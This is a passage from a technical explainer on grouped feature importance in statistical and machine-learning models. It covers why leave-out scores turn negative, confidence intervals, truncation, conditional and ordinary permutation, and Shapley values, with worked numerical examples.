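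Negative scores can mislead when groups share signal. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, at a correlation of 0.99 and a noise variance of 1, $A$ has an intrinsic importance of 0.0199. With fewer than about 55 training rows, the expected scores of $A$ and $B$ are both negative. With 40 rows, removing either one alone lowers the expected squared error by 0.008, while removing both raises it by about 4.03. An analyst who deleted every group with a negative score at once, instead of one at a time, would lose most of the signal.

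These figures depend on the assumptions. In simulations, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the formulas understate the risk when the features have heavy tails and there are few rows. Penalties such as the lasso's can keep a useless group's coefficients near zero, which brings the negative score closer to zero. The formula also stops applying when there are as many features as rows. In very large models, adding columns can lower the test error again (the "double descent" in the Fourier series paper's title), and a useless group could then score above zero.

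### Other causes and how to recognise them

If excess risk is making the score negative, the score should move steadily toward zero as training rows are added, which is a different pattern from those that other causes produce. Halving the training data should roughly double the score's magnitude, or more than double it when there are few rows per feature.

**Test-set noise.** The identity describes expected losses, but the analyst averages losses over a limited number of test rows. A group whose true score is zero or slightly positive can therefore score below zero by chance. The sign then tends to change from one test set to the next, and the typical size of the score shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test rows.

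Randomness in training can push a score below zero, because neural networks and random forests give different models when the random seed changes. If the sign changes with the seed while the data splits stay the same, training randomness is the likely cause. A single bad run of the full model lowers every group's score, as in the mlr-org tutorial. *AICO* (2025), which proposes a significance test for features, notes that small differences between two separately fitted models may not cancel across test rows and can carry over into the test statistic. The problem appeared to be worse in classification.

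Tuning only one of the two models favours that model. If the analyst tunes each reduced model but leaves the full model at its default settings, scores can turn negative. Reusing the full model's tuned settings for the reduced models tends to push LOGO scores up instead.

Reusing the full model's settings can make leave-in scores negative. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* tuned boosted trees on all the features and kept the settings, including the number of trees, for models trained on one feature. In one set of simulations, the features mattered only through interactions, so every single-feature score should have been zero. But the absolute values of the estimated scores added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the target. For two pretrained models that needed no tuning, the totals were about 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance. The paper warns that reusing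 the settings can cause overfitting and negative estimates, and that this may explain some of the difference. Tuning the full and single-feature models separately, on the same budget, would test this.

**A metric other than the training loss.** Williamson and colleagues stress that the best predictor depends on the performance measure. Training on squared error fits a model to the mean, but the median minimizes absolute error. Suppose the target is 0 on 90% of days. On the other days it is +10 if a flag is on and −10 if it is off, and the flag is on half the time. With the flag, the best prediction under squared error is +1 or −1. Without it, the best prediction is 0. Removing the flag raises the squared error from 9 to 10, a score of +1. But it lowers the absolute error from 1.8 to 1, a score of −0.8, even with unlimited data and perfect training. If a negative score becomes positive when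 the analyst switches to the training loss, the choice of metric made it negative.

Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve are safer in this respect. Williamson and colleagues show that the true class probabilities are optimal for both, with a cutoff of one half for accuracy. Training a model on log loss pushes its predictions toward those same probabilities.

A shift between training and test data can push a score below zero. Suppose rentals rise by one unit per degree and the model gives the two weather stations' thermometers equal weight. After training, the second thermometer starts reading 4 degrees too high. The full model is then off by 2, which adds 4 to its squared error. A model without the second station is unaffected, so that station scores −4. A model without the first station is off by 4, which adds 16, so the first station scores +12. The fault makes the second station look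 harmful and the first look essential, although they were interchangeable in the training data.

More training rows from before the fault would not help. The negative score would persist in tests on later days but largely disappear in a test on randomly chosen days from the training period. This kind of negative score is worth acting on because the group is worsening forecasts that people are using.

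### Noise groups in a simulation

Zhao and Williamson's simulation with overlapping groups shows that two procedures can give scores of opposite sign to useless groups. Only the first three of the 14 groups contained any of the 120 predictive features. Each of the 500 repetitions had 2,000 observations, and both procedures used logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

| | Minipatch ensemble | Refitting |
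|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the 11 noise groups | −0.0050 to −0.0024 | 0.0016 to 0.0029 |
| Standard deviation across repetitions | 0.0010 to 0.0018 | 0.0034 to 0.0044 |
| 95% intervals entirely above zero | 0% to 0.2% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The negative averages under the minipatch procedure are too consistent to be test-set noise. They lie more than two standard deviations below zero, measured by the spread of single repetitions, and an average over 500 repetitions is far more precise than any one of them. Zhao and Williamson say the values imply only that leaving out the noise groups did not increase the ensemble's error on average, not that those groups have negative scientific importance.

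The design of the ensemble may explain the negative scores. Each small model used five of the 14 groups, so about 77% of them drew at least one of the three groups with signal. To score a noise group, the procedure keeps only the small models that did not draw it. These models drew their five groups from the remaining 13, so about 80% of them drew a group with signal. The reduced ensemble therefore has a higher share of useful models than the full one and, in terms of the identity, a lower excess risk. Where a noise group overlaps with others, the procedure excludes still more models without signal, which may be why some scores were about twice as negative as others.

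### Intervals from paired loss differences

To judge whether a negative score could be test-set noise, the analyst can compute the difference in loss separately for each test row. Here is a small case with eight rows and squared errors:

| Test row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Reduced model | 5 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 7.0 |
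| Difference | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The score is −0.5. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.51, so the standard error is $1.51/\sqrt{8} = 0.53$. With eight rows, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either way, from −1.76 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with a positive score. If 800 rows had the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.60 to −0.40, and the reduced model would clearly be better.

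Pairing makes the interval much narrower. Rows that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and subtracting row by row removes this shared difficulty. If the analyst treated the two sets of losses as independent samples, the standard error would be 4.15, about eight times as large. The calculation still assumes that the test rows are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive days.

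This interval applies to two particular trained models, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on other data. The analyst can include that variation by repeating the whole procedure on many random splits, but the training sets overlap, so the scores are not independent. Burk and colleagues offer a corrected t-test for this. With $m$ splits, it multiplies the variance of the scores by $1/m + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ instead of $1/m$. They cite a recommendation to use 25 splits with 90% of the rows for training, which makes the corrected standard error nearly twice the uncorrected one. They add that nobody has specifically investigated how well the test works for LOCO.

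An analyst who tests many groups also needs to correct for multiple testing. Burk and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni-Holm method when avoiding any false positive is the priority. In exploratory work, limiting the expected share of false positives is often enough, for instance with the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

### Why standard intervals fail when the true score is zero

The paired interval is reasonable for the fitted importance of two given models. It becomes unreliable for intrinsic importance when the true value is zero, which is the relevant case for a redundant group.

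*Zipper* (2023) uses an example that is almost the smallest possible LOGO score. The full model predicts the training mean $\bar{Y}_{\text{tr}}$ for every case, and the reduced model always predicts zero. With a test mean of $\bar{Y}_{\text{te}}$, the score is

$$2\,\bar{Y}_{\text{te}}\bar{Y}_{\text{tr}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{tr}}^2$$

If the true mean is $m$, the intrinsic importance is $m^2$ and the expected score is $m^2 - \sigma^2/n$. When $m$ is not zero, the random error in the score shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is roughly normally distributed, as standard intervals require. When $m$ is zero, both terms of the score are products of two small random quantities, so the error shrinks like $1/n$ and has a skewed distribution. In this case, with Gaussian data and training and test sets of equal size, the score is negative in about 65% of samples, whatever that size is.

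The same thing happens with real models. If a group adds nothing, the best predictors with and without it agree on every row, so any observed difference in loss comes from estimation error. With more data, the standard error and the bias from excess risk shrink at the same rate. In least squares with equally many training and test rows, the expected score of a useless group of $k$ columns is about $\sqrt{k}/2$ standard errors below zero in large samples. For ten columns that is 1.6 standard errors, so roughly a third of nominal 95% intervals would miss the true value of zero, however much data the analyst collects.

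Williamson and colleagues propose sample splitting, which estimates the full model's loss on one part of the data and the reduced model's loss on another. Each estimated loss is approximately normally distributed even if the group is useless, and so is the difference between them, because they are independent. But splitting loses the benefit of comparing both models on the same rows. In the eight-row example, with four rows for each model and the same spread of losses, the standard error would rise from 0.53 to about 5.9. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports a substantial loss of statistical power in practice.

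Splitting also makes it possible to test whether a group's importance exceeds some minimum $b$. Williamson and colleagues recommend considering this because, with enough data, even a trivial contribution becomes statistically significant. The test rejects the hypothesis that the importance is $b$ or less when

$$\frac{\text{loss without the group} - \text{loss with all features} - b}{\text{standard error}} > z_{1-\alpha}$$

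where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.64 for a test at the 5% level. The rental company could set $b$ to the smallest improvement that would justify a station's subscription. A one-sided interval suits this test better than a two-sided one, which loses power because zero is at the edge of the possible values.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose a simpler remedy, which is to widen the original interval by $s/\sqrt{n}$ on each side, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the target. When the true score is zero, the estimate's error shrinks faster than this margin, so the interval eventually covers zero. They say the method is quite insensitive to the constant, but the score is in squared units and $s$ is not, so it seems wise to standardise the target first. With 1,000 rows, the margin is then 0.032, so the score of a group that explains less than about 3% of the target's variance cannot be distinguished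 from zero.

Another proposal adds random noise to the estimate, which Verdinelli and Wasserman consider unnecessary. They call all three methods ad hoc. As far as they know, nobody has found an interval that is valid everywhere and also as short as possible near zero.

Later work has tried to avoid these drawbacks. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) replaces the interval at zero with a randomisation test that is valid in finite samples and needs neither splitting nor added noise. But the test relies on an independence assumption that an analyst would have to justify before applying the idea to correlated groups. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, try to make intervals more stable in small samples by updating the estimate repeatedly. Their method works for a form of permutation importance, but they say it does not apply directly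 to scores based on retraining.

### What truncation hides

Some analysts replace negative scores with zero. This is defensible for a single estimate of intrinsic importance, because the true value cannot be negative, so zero is always closer to it than a negative estimate. It is wrong when the score is meant to describe the trained models, because a zero would leave out the fact that they predicted better without the group.

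Truncating negative scores to zero also removes evidence about the analysis. If most groups score below zero, the full model may be overfitted or badly trained, and a table of zeros would hide this. The negative scores of useless groups indicate how large a positive score could arise by chance. If several groups score around −0.02 because of test-set noise, a score of +0.02 for another group is weak evidence that it matters. After truncation, a group that has become harmful because of a shift in the data also looks the same as one that makes no difference.

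Setting negative scores to zero can also make their intervals misleading. Zhao and Williamson did this with minipatch scores in an analysis of 611 HIV-1 pseudoviruses, where the task was to predict from genetic features whether an antibody would neutralise them. They kept each standard error and centred the interval on zero. With a score of −0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, this would change a 90% interval from (−0.036, −0.004) to (−0.016, 0.016), which includes zero and so would hide a clearly negative result.

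Truncation biases average scores upwards because it removes only negative errors. If a useless group's scores are normally distributed around zero, their average after truncation is 0.4 standard deviations above zero. This may be why the refitted noise groups in Zhao and Williamson's simulation averaged slightly more than zero. In the HIV analysis, they truncated the minipatch scores to have "a common nonnegative reporting convention across the two procedures", which suggests that the refitting procedure already reported no negative values. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* keeps the signs, so negative estimates count as errors when it compares algorithms. Anyone who truncates can avoid most of these problems by also publishing the original scores and their intervals.

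## Permuting a group instead of removing it

Grouped permutation importance is the rise in loss when an analyst shuffles a group's columns across the test rows without retraining the model. It takes far less computation than LOGO. It can also give a high score to a group whose signal another group duplicates, depending on how the training algorithm divided the shared signal between them. However, shuffling can force the model to predict for combinations of feature values that never occur. Fixing this problem turns the method back into LOGO, which gives near-zero scores to groups with duplicated signal.

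### What the shuffle measures

Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for single features in random forests, and other researchers extended it to all kinds of models and to groups. Au and colleagues define the grouped version as

$$\text{GPFI}(G) = E[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

where $\tilde{X}_G$ has the same distribution as the group's real values but is independent of the target and of all other features.

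The analyst trains one model and records its test loss, then shuffles the group's columns, using the same random order for each. In the bike-rental table, each day would keep its own calendar values and second-station readings but get the first station's temperature, humidity and wind from another day. The model predicts from the altered rows, and the score is the new loss minus the old one. The analyst averages the score over several random orders to reduce noise. With ten groups and five folds, this requires five model fits, compared with 1,505 for LOGO at xplainfi's default settings.

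For a linear model, the score has a simple form. Shuffling feature $j$ replaces $X_j$ with an independent value $\tilde{X}_j$ and changes the prediction error from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \beta_j(X_j - \tilde{X}_j)$. The two values have the same variance and are independent, so their difference has twice that variance, and the squared error rises by

$$\beta_j^2\,E[(X_j - \tilde{X}_j)^2] = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$$

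Setting the column to its mean would increase the loss by only half as much as shuffling it, because shuffling removes the right value and also inserts a wrong one. A group's score is twice the variance of the sum of its terms.

In the example with $Y = A + B + C + \text{noise}$, each feature scores 2 when permuted alone, whatever the correlation between $A$ and $B$. LOGO gave $A$ only 0.0975 at a correlation of 0.95. Permuting $A$ and $B$ together as one group gives a score of $4 + 4\rho$, or 7.8 at the same correlation. Shuffling the two columns in different random orders would give only 5.9, because the shuffled values of $A$ and $B$ would no longer be correlated. The group's score of 7.8 exceeds the variance of 4.9 that all three features explain together, so permutation scores are not shares of the explained variance.

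### Why permutation can also miss shared signal

Bladen and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that correlation does not affect permutation importance, apart from any effect on the features' variances. Their proof assumes that the estimated coefficients equal the true ones. When features are strongly correlated, many sets of coefficients predict almost equally well, and the algorithm determines which set the model uses.

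Suppose that $m$ columns are exact copies of one standard normal signal, and that the signal affects the target with coefficient $\beta$. Any coefficients that add up to $\beta$ give the same predictions. If the model spreads the effect evenly, each copy has the coefficient $\beta/m$ and therefore scores

$$2\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{2\beta^2}{m^2}$$

| Copies of the signal (β = 1) | Permutation score of each copy | All copies shuffled as one group | LOGO of each copy |
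|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |

With ten copies, each copy's score is 1% of what a single copy would get. So permutation importance also understates shared signal, though more gradually than LOGO.

Ridge regression tends to spread weight in this way. It penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is $\beta^2/m$ for an even split and $\beta^2$ if one copy has all the weight. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is $|\beta|$ in both cases, so its penalty doesn't favour an even split. When the copies are slightly noisy, the lasso often keeps the one that happens to fit the training rows best. That copy then scores about $2\beta^2$ and the others score zero. With a new sample, the lasso may keep a different copy.

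The same freedom exists when the features are not exact copies. If $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.99, a model that predicts $A + B + C$ and one that predicts $1.99A + C$ differ in expected squared error by 0.0199. $A$ and $B$ both score 2 in the first model, while $A$ scores 7.92 and $B$ scores zero in the second. Each set of scores describes its own model correctly, but neither is a reliable guide to what the data contain.

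Permuting correlated features in a random forest can overstate or understate their importance. The scikit-learn tutorial *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a forest on breast cancer data and reaches 97% test accuracy. Shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy on the training rows by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test rows look like chance. The forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, so it learns to use many features that carry similar information. When the tutorial keeps one feature from each cluster of correlated features and retrains, accuracy is still 97%. The drops from shuffling may be small partly because accuracy does not register small changes in predicted probability.

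Bladen and colleagues describe the opposite tendency. At each split, a tree chooses the feature that most improves the fit. If two nearly identical features each have a coefficient of 2, a split on either one captures an effect of almost 4, so both are strong candidates for the early splits, ahead of independent features with the same coefficient. Which tendency appears probably depends on whether the correlated features each add their own effect or divide a single effect among themselves, and an analyst cannot tell this from the scores alone.

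### Predictions for cases that never occur

Shuffling one group of features breaks its link with all the others. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose features include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how the algorithm extrapolates.

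Such rows are common even with two ordinary numerical features. At a correlation of 0.95, the difference $A - B$ has a standard deviation of 0.32, and only about one real row in 370 has a difference more than three standard deviations from zero. After $A$ is shuffled, about half of all rows have a difference that large.

Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences in a simulation with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a linear target with very little noise. The first five features all had a coefficient of 1, and the largest of the other coefficients were 1.2 and 1.5. With independent features, linear regression, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 and repeated the experiment 50 times with 2,000 rows. Linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forests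 and networks placed the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In this simulation, the error occurred only when features were correlated and the model was flexible.

A smaller experiment shows how the error arises in a forest. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on 200 rows each. The target depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the average prediction depended on $x_1$ alone, as it should. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, it depended on both. A tree's prediction in an empty corner is an average of training rows from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature the tree split on. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into these corners and changes their predictions, so $x_2$ appears important even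 though it is irrelevant. Neural networks failed differently. When 100 networks were trained on such data, their predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners than elsewhere.

The damage can be much larger in models that can predict extreme values. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to house prices in 506 Boston districts. The model explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, whereas always predicting the mean price would give a total squared error of only about 84. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations of feature values, the increase fell to 0.72. Unrestricted shuffling hardly affected a random forest trained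 on the same data, presumably because the forest averages training prices and so cannot predict outside their range.

The ordinary and restricted scores can differ even when the model extrapolates well. In the linear example, the model is correct everywhere, but restricting the shuffle still lowers the score of $A$ from 2 to 0.195 because $B$ nearly determines $A$. Absurd predictions and simulations with a known answer are better evidence of bad extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation inflates a feature's permutation score. In its simulations, the p-values identified correlated features with inflated scores, so an analyst could use the test to decide whether to run a more computationally intensive method.

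Shuffled rows remain irrelevant even when the model is perfect. If $Y = A - B + \text{noise}$, where $A$ and $B$ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.95, the features explain a variance of 0.1, but shuffling $A$ raises the expected squared error by 2. That increase is correct if $A$ and $B$ stop being correlated, for instance because a sensor fails, but it is of little use for estimating how much predictive information a group supplies under normal conditions.

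### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a group's values with draws that preserve its dependence on the other features, so the model is tested only on realistic rows. For example, the first weather station would get readings that are plausible given the calendar and the second station's readings for that day.

For the best predictor under squared error, this score is exactly twice the LOGO score. Let $X'_G$ be a new draw of the group given $X_{-G}$, made without looking at the target. As in the derivation of the LOGO formula, the cross term with the noise vanishes, so the rise in loss is

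$$E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu(X'_G, X_{-G}))^2\big]$$

Among cases with the same values outside $G$, the two predictions in this expression are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so the score equals

$$2\,E\big[\text{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-G})\big] = 2\,\text{LOGO}(G)$$

Du and colleagues prove this equality and build the factor of one half into their definition of conditional permutation, so the two scores are equal. Hooker and Mentch prove a version for least squares. In the example, $A$ scores $2 \times 0.0975 = 0.195$ at a correlation of 0.95 and zero if $B$ is an exact copy. Conditional permutation avoids the unrealistic rows, but it again gives a redundant group a score near zero. Zhu and Apley object to it for the same reason they object to dropping a feature and refitting. Au and colleagues left conditional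 versions out of their comparison because those scores instead measure a group's additional contribution once the other features are known.

The equality need not hold for other losses. Suppose a fair coin flip, unrelated to all other features, fully determines a yes/no outcome. Removing the flip raises the best predictor's log loss from 0 to 0.69. Redrawing it makes the model assign zero probability to the true outcome half the time, so the log loss becomes infinite.

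The two scores also behave differently when the model is imperfect. If a group adds nothing to the others, its LOGO score tends to be negative because of excess risk. Conditional permutation uses the same model before and after the redraw, and the redrawn rows for such a group have the same distribution as the real ones. The group's expected permutation score under squared error is therefore zero, however badly the model fits, as long as the draws come from the correct conditional distribution. Individual scores can still be negative by chance. But a group with unique signal also scores zero if the model failed to learn that signal.

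Getting the draws right is the hard part, and it usually takes at least one additional model. Methods include the following:

- **Shuffling within bins.** The analyst exchanges values only between rows whose other features are similar. Zhu and Apley point out that with many other features, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, and the shuffle may then extrapolate again.
- **Shuffling residuals.** A model predicts the group from the other features, and the analyst shuffles its errors and adds them back to the predictions. This is exact only if the errors are independent of the other features. If the two weather stations disagree more on stormy days, the method would give some calm days a stormy day's disagreement.
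- **Using normal scores.** Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffled residuals could fall outside the range of the data. They first convert each column to the corresponding quantiles of a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals there and convert the results back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence, which means that the converted columns are jointly normal.
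- **Knockoffs.** These are artificial columns that imitate the originals and their correlations. Borgonovo and colleagues generate them after the same conversion to normal quantiles.

In a rerun of the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct conditional score of the two correlated features falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Their residual method came very close to these values for linear regression and neural networks, but did so less reliably for forests. But on the Boston data, the land-zoning feature scored 0.72 with residuals and 54 with knockoffs. The model and the data were the same, so the method of drawing values changed the score by a factor of 75. An analyst who reports a conditional score should therefore state how the values were drawn and check that the resulting rows look like real ones.

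### A block-based method with p-values

*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) applies conditional permutation to whole groups. They argue that single-feature scores become uninformative when hundreds of columns overlap, and that scoring correlated columns as one block recovers some statistical power. Their method, block-based conditional permutation importance, trains a predictor, by default a neural network, and then uses a random forest to predict the group's columns from all the others. It either shuffles the forest's residuals or samples replacement values from its leaves, and compares the predictor's squared errors before and after the change, row by row. Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives a test statistic and a p-value.

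The main simulation had 1,000 rows and ten groups of five features. The correlation was 0.8 within groups and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between them. The target was a linear function of one feature from each of the first five groups, with coefficients between 0.5 and 3 in absolute value. The other five groups were irrelevant once those five features were known. Chamma and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and counted how often an irrelevant group had a p-value below 0.05.

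Conditional permutation with the neural network kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% for every correlation tested. The same network with ordinary shuffling produced too many false positives when the groups were strongly correlated. Conditional permutation with a random forest did better than ordinary shuffling but still missed the 5% target at high correlations. The forest also predicted less well, explaining about 80% of the variance compared with about 95% for the network.

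The simulation did not include nearly duplicated groups. At the highest setting, all 50 features have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and the 45 features outside a group leave about 20% of the variance of its relevant feature unexplained, about as much as $A$ keeps at a correlation of 0.9 with $B$. The results therefore show that the method can avoid false positives among correlated groups, but not that it would detect a group whose signal is almost entirely shared. By the equality with LOGO, such a group would score close to zero.

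Large groups make the method slow, because the forest has to predict every column. Chamma and colleagues add a network layer that compresses each group into a few summary values, and they permute those values instead of the original columns. In a second simulation, with 1,000 features in ten groups, this roughly halved the computing time and identified the important groups about as well as the method without the layer.

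They also predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, from groups of brain-imaging and social measurements. All but one of the brain groups were significant at the 0.001 level, as were lifestyle and education, which suggests that lifestyle and education add information the brain scans lack. Without the groups that were not significant, the model still explained about 80% of the variance, with an average error of 2.9 years, and was not visibly worse than the full model. The model could therefore do without all of these groups at once, which is a stronger finding than ten separate scores near zero. Some of the removed groups could still predict age well on their own.

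Du and colleagues cite later work by Reyero Lobo and others (2025) that extends conditional permutation from squared error to general losses.

### Scores that try to remove the correlation

The formula for the decorrelated LOCO score that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed, which treats the group as independent of the other features, is

$$\psi_0(G) = E\big[(\mu(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G}) - \mu_0(X_{-G}))^2\big]$$

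where $\mu_0(X_{-G})$ is the average of $\mu$ over all values of the group, whether or not they are plausible given the other features. In a linear model, the score equals the variance of the group's own contribution, which is $2 + 2\rho$ for $A$ and $B$ as one group.

For an additive model that predicts perfectly, ordinary permutation importance is twice the decorrelated score. Borgonovo and colleagues state this for any perfect predictor, but it can fail when the model is not additive, because the original rows in the comparison still contain the correlation. For example, if $\mu = WZ$ and both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the permutation score of $W$ is $2 + 2\rho^2$, while twice the decorrelated score is always 2.

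The two measures share the problem of unrealistic rows. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the resulting error low-density bias, since the formula needs accurate predictions where there are few data or none. A standard statistical correction exists in principle, but it weights rows by

$$\frac{p(X_G)\,p(X_{-G})}{p(X_G, X_{-G})}$$

where $p$ is a probability density. With strong correlation, this ratio is enormous for unusual rows and difficult to estimate. In four simulated examples with 10,000 rows each, confidence intervals based on random forests contained the true value in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of 100 runs. Restricting the shape of the model helped. Verdinelli and Wasserman assumed that the group acts linearly, apart from simple interactions with the other features, and estimated the rest with smooth additive curves. Coverage rose to between 85% and 98%, but this depends on the assumed shape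 being roughly right.

When $A$ and $B$ are exact copies, even unlimited data cannot show whether the true function is $A + B$, $2A$ or $2B$, for which the decorrelated score of $A$ would be 1, 4 or 0 respectively. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an infinitely wide confidence interval the appropriate result in this case. Ordinary permutation importance does not show this uncertainty and returns the score for whichever function the algorithm fitted.

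Normalised LOCO, in which Verdinelli and Wasserman divide by the feature's leftover variance, avoids the unrealistic rows:

$$\frac{E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{E\big[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\big]}$$

Here is how the measures compare for $A$ in the three-feature example, assuming the best predictor:

| Correlation of A and B | LOGO | Conditional permutation | Ordinary permutation | Decorrelated LOCO | Normalised LOCO |
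|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.195 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | depends on the model | cannot be determined | 0/0 |

The values in the last column are constant, but estimates of them become less precise at high correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the numerator and denominator are both 0.0199, so an error of 0.01 in the LOCO score changes the result by about 0.5. In nonlinear models, dividing by the leftover variance can also make the distortion worse. In the earlier example with $Y = W^2Z^2 + \text{noise}$, a correlation of 0.71 raised LOCO from 6 to 16.5. The leftover variance at that correlation is one half, so normalised LOCO rises to 33, while the decorrelated score stays at 6.

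Groups add a further difficulty because their leftover variance is a matrix. In one example, Verdinelli and Wasserman divide by the sum of its diagonal entries, but they note that other choices are possible and that none recovers the sum of squared coefficients. When $A$ and $B$ form one group, dividing by this sum gives $1 + \rho$, so the score still depends on the correlation within the group.

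Disentangled feature importance, proposed by Du and colleagues, instead transforms the features into independent hidden variables, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with each hidden variable. For linear models with Gaussian features, this reproduces a classical way of dividing up the explained variance. At a correlation of 0.95, $A$ and $B$ each get 1.95 and $C$ gets 1, which add up to the full 4.9.

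This method gives credit to features that are merely correlated with the signal. If the target were $B + C + \text{noise}$, $A$ would still score 0.45. Du and colleagues intend this, and they warn against reading a high score as evidence that a feature is indispensable. The result also depends on how the analyst constructs the hidden variables. For exact copies with coefficients of 1, Du and colleagues' example gives each copy a score of 4, whereas the classical formula approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1.

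## Dividing shared credit with Shapley values

LOGO measures what each group adds to a model that already includes all the others, so when two weather stations carry the same signal, neither gets credit for it. Grouped Shapley importance adds the groups in every possible order and averages each group's contribution. Each station then gets credit for the shared signal in the orders where it comes before the other. The approach adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

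### The value function

A value function $v(S)$ assigns a predictive value to every combination $S$ of groups. Au and colleagues give the LOGI score of all the columns in $S$ together as one option. With no groups, the value is zero. Under squared error and with the best predictors, $v(S)$ is the variance of the target that $S$ explains.

With $k$ groups, the grouped Shapley importance of $G$ is

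$$\phi(G) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{G\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all combinations that do not contain $G$, and $|S|$ is the number of groups in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ arrive before $G$.

The term in brackets is the group's LOGI when $S$ is empty and its LOGO when $S$ contains all the other groups. Each has a weight of $1/k$, so with two groups the Shapley score is the average of LOGI and LOGO. With ten groups, LOGI and LOGO together get only a fifth of the weight, and the rest is spread over 510 intermediate combinations.

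### The calculation for three features

In the example with $Y = A + B + C + \text{noise}$, at a correlation of 0.95 between $A$ and $B$, the best predictors give these values:

| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 3.8025 |
| B | 3.8025 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 3.9 |
| A and C | 4.8025 |
| B and C | 4.8025 |
| A, B and C | 4.9 |

$A$ is worth so much on its own because it also stands in for $B$. The best prediction from $A$ alone is $1.95A$, which has a variance of $1.95^2 = 3.8025$. Once $A$ is in the model, $B$ adds only $3.9 - 3.8025 = 0.0975$. The three features can arrive in six orders:

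| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.8025 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 3.8025 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0.0975 | 3.8025 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0.0975 | 3.8025 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 3.8025 | 0.0975 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0.0975 | 3.8025 | 1 |
| Average | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1 |

The averages add up to 4.9, the variance that the three features explain together, so we can say that $A$ accounts for about 40% of it. The LOGO scores add up to only 1.195 because they leave out the shared signal, and the LOGI scores add up to 8.605 because they count it twice.

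At other correlations, $A$'s score is the average of $(1+\rho)^2$ and $1-\rho^2$, which is $1+\rho$. As the correlation grows from 0 to 1, this score rises from 1 to 2, while LOGO falls from 1 to 0. Verdinelli and Wasserman also found in simulations that the two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. They write that one might have hoped the Shapley value would fall between LOCO and decorrelated LOCO. In this example, with $\rho = 0.95$, the Shapley value is 1.95, which is above both LOCO (0.0975) and decorrelated LOCO (1).

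Shapley scores can distinguish cases with the same LOGO score. When the target was $A - B + \text{noise}$, the LOGO score of $A$ was also 0.0975, but its Shapley score was 0.05, half of the 0.1 that the two features explain together.

Shapley scores also distinguish useful features from useless ones better in small samples. With 40 training rows and a correlation of 0.99, least squares gave $A$ an expected LOGO of −0.008, a score that a useless feature could also have. The same calculation gives $A$ an expected Shapley score of 1.97, while a feature of pure noise would still score around zero or slightly below.

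### Retraining or permuting

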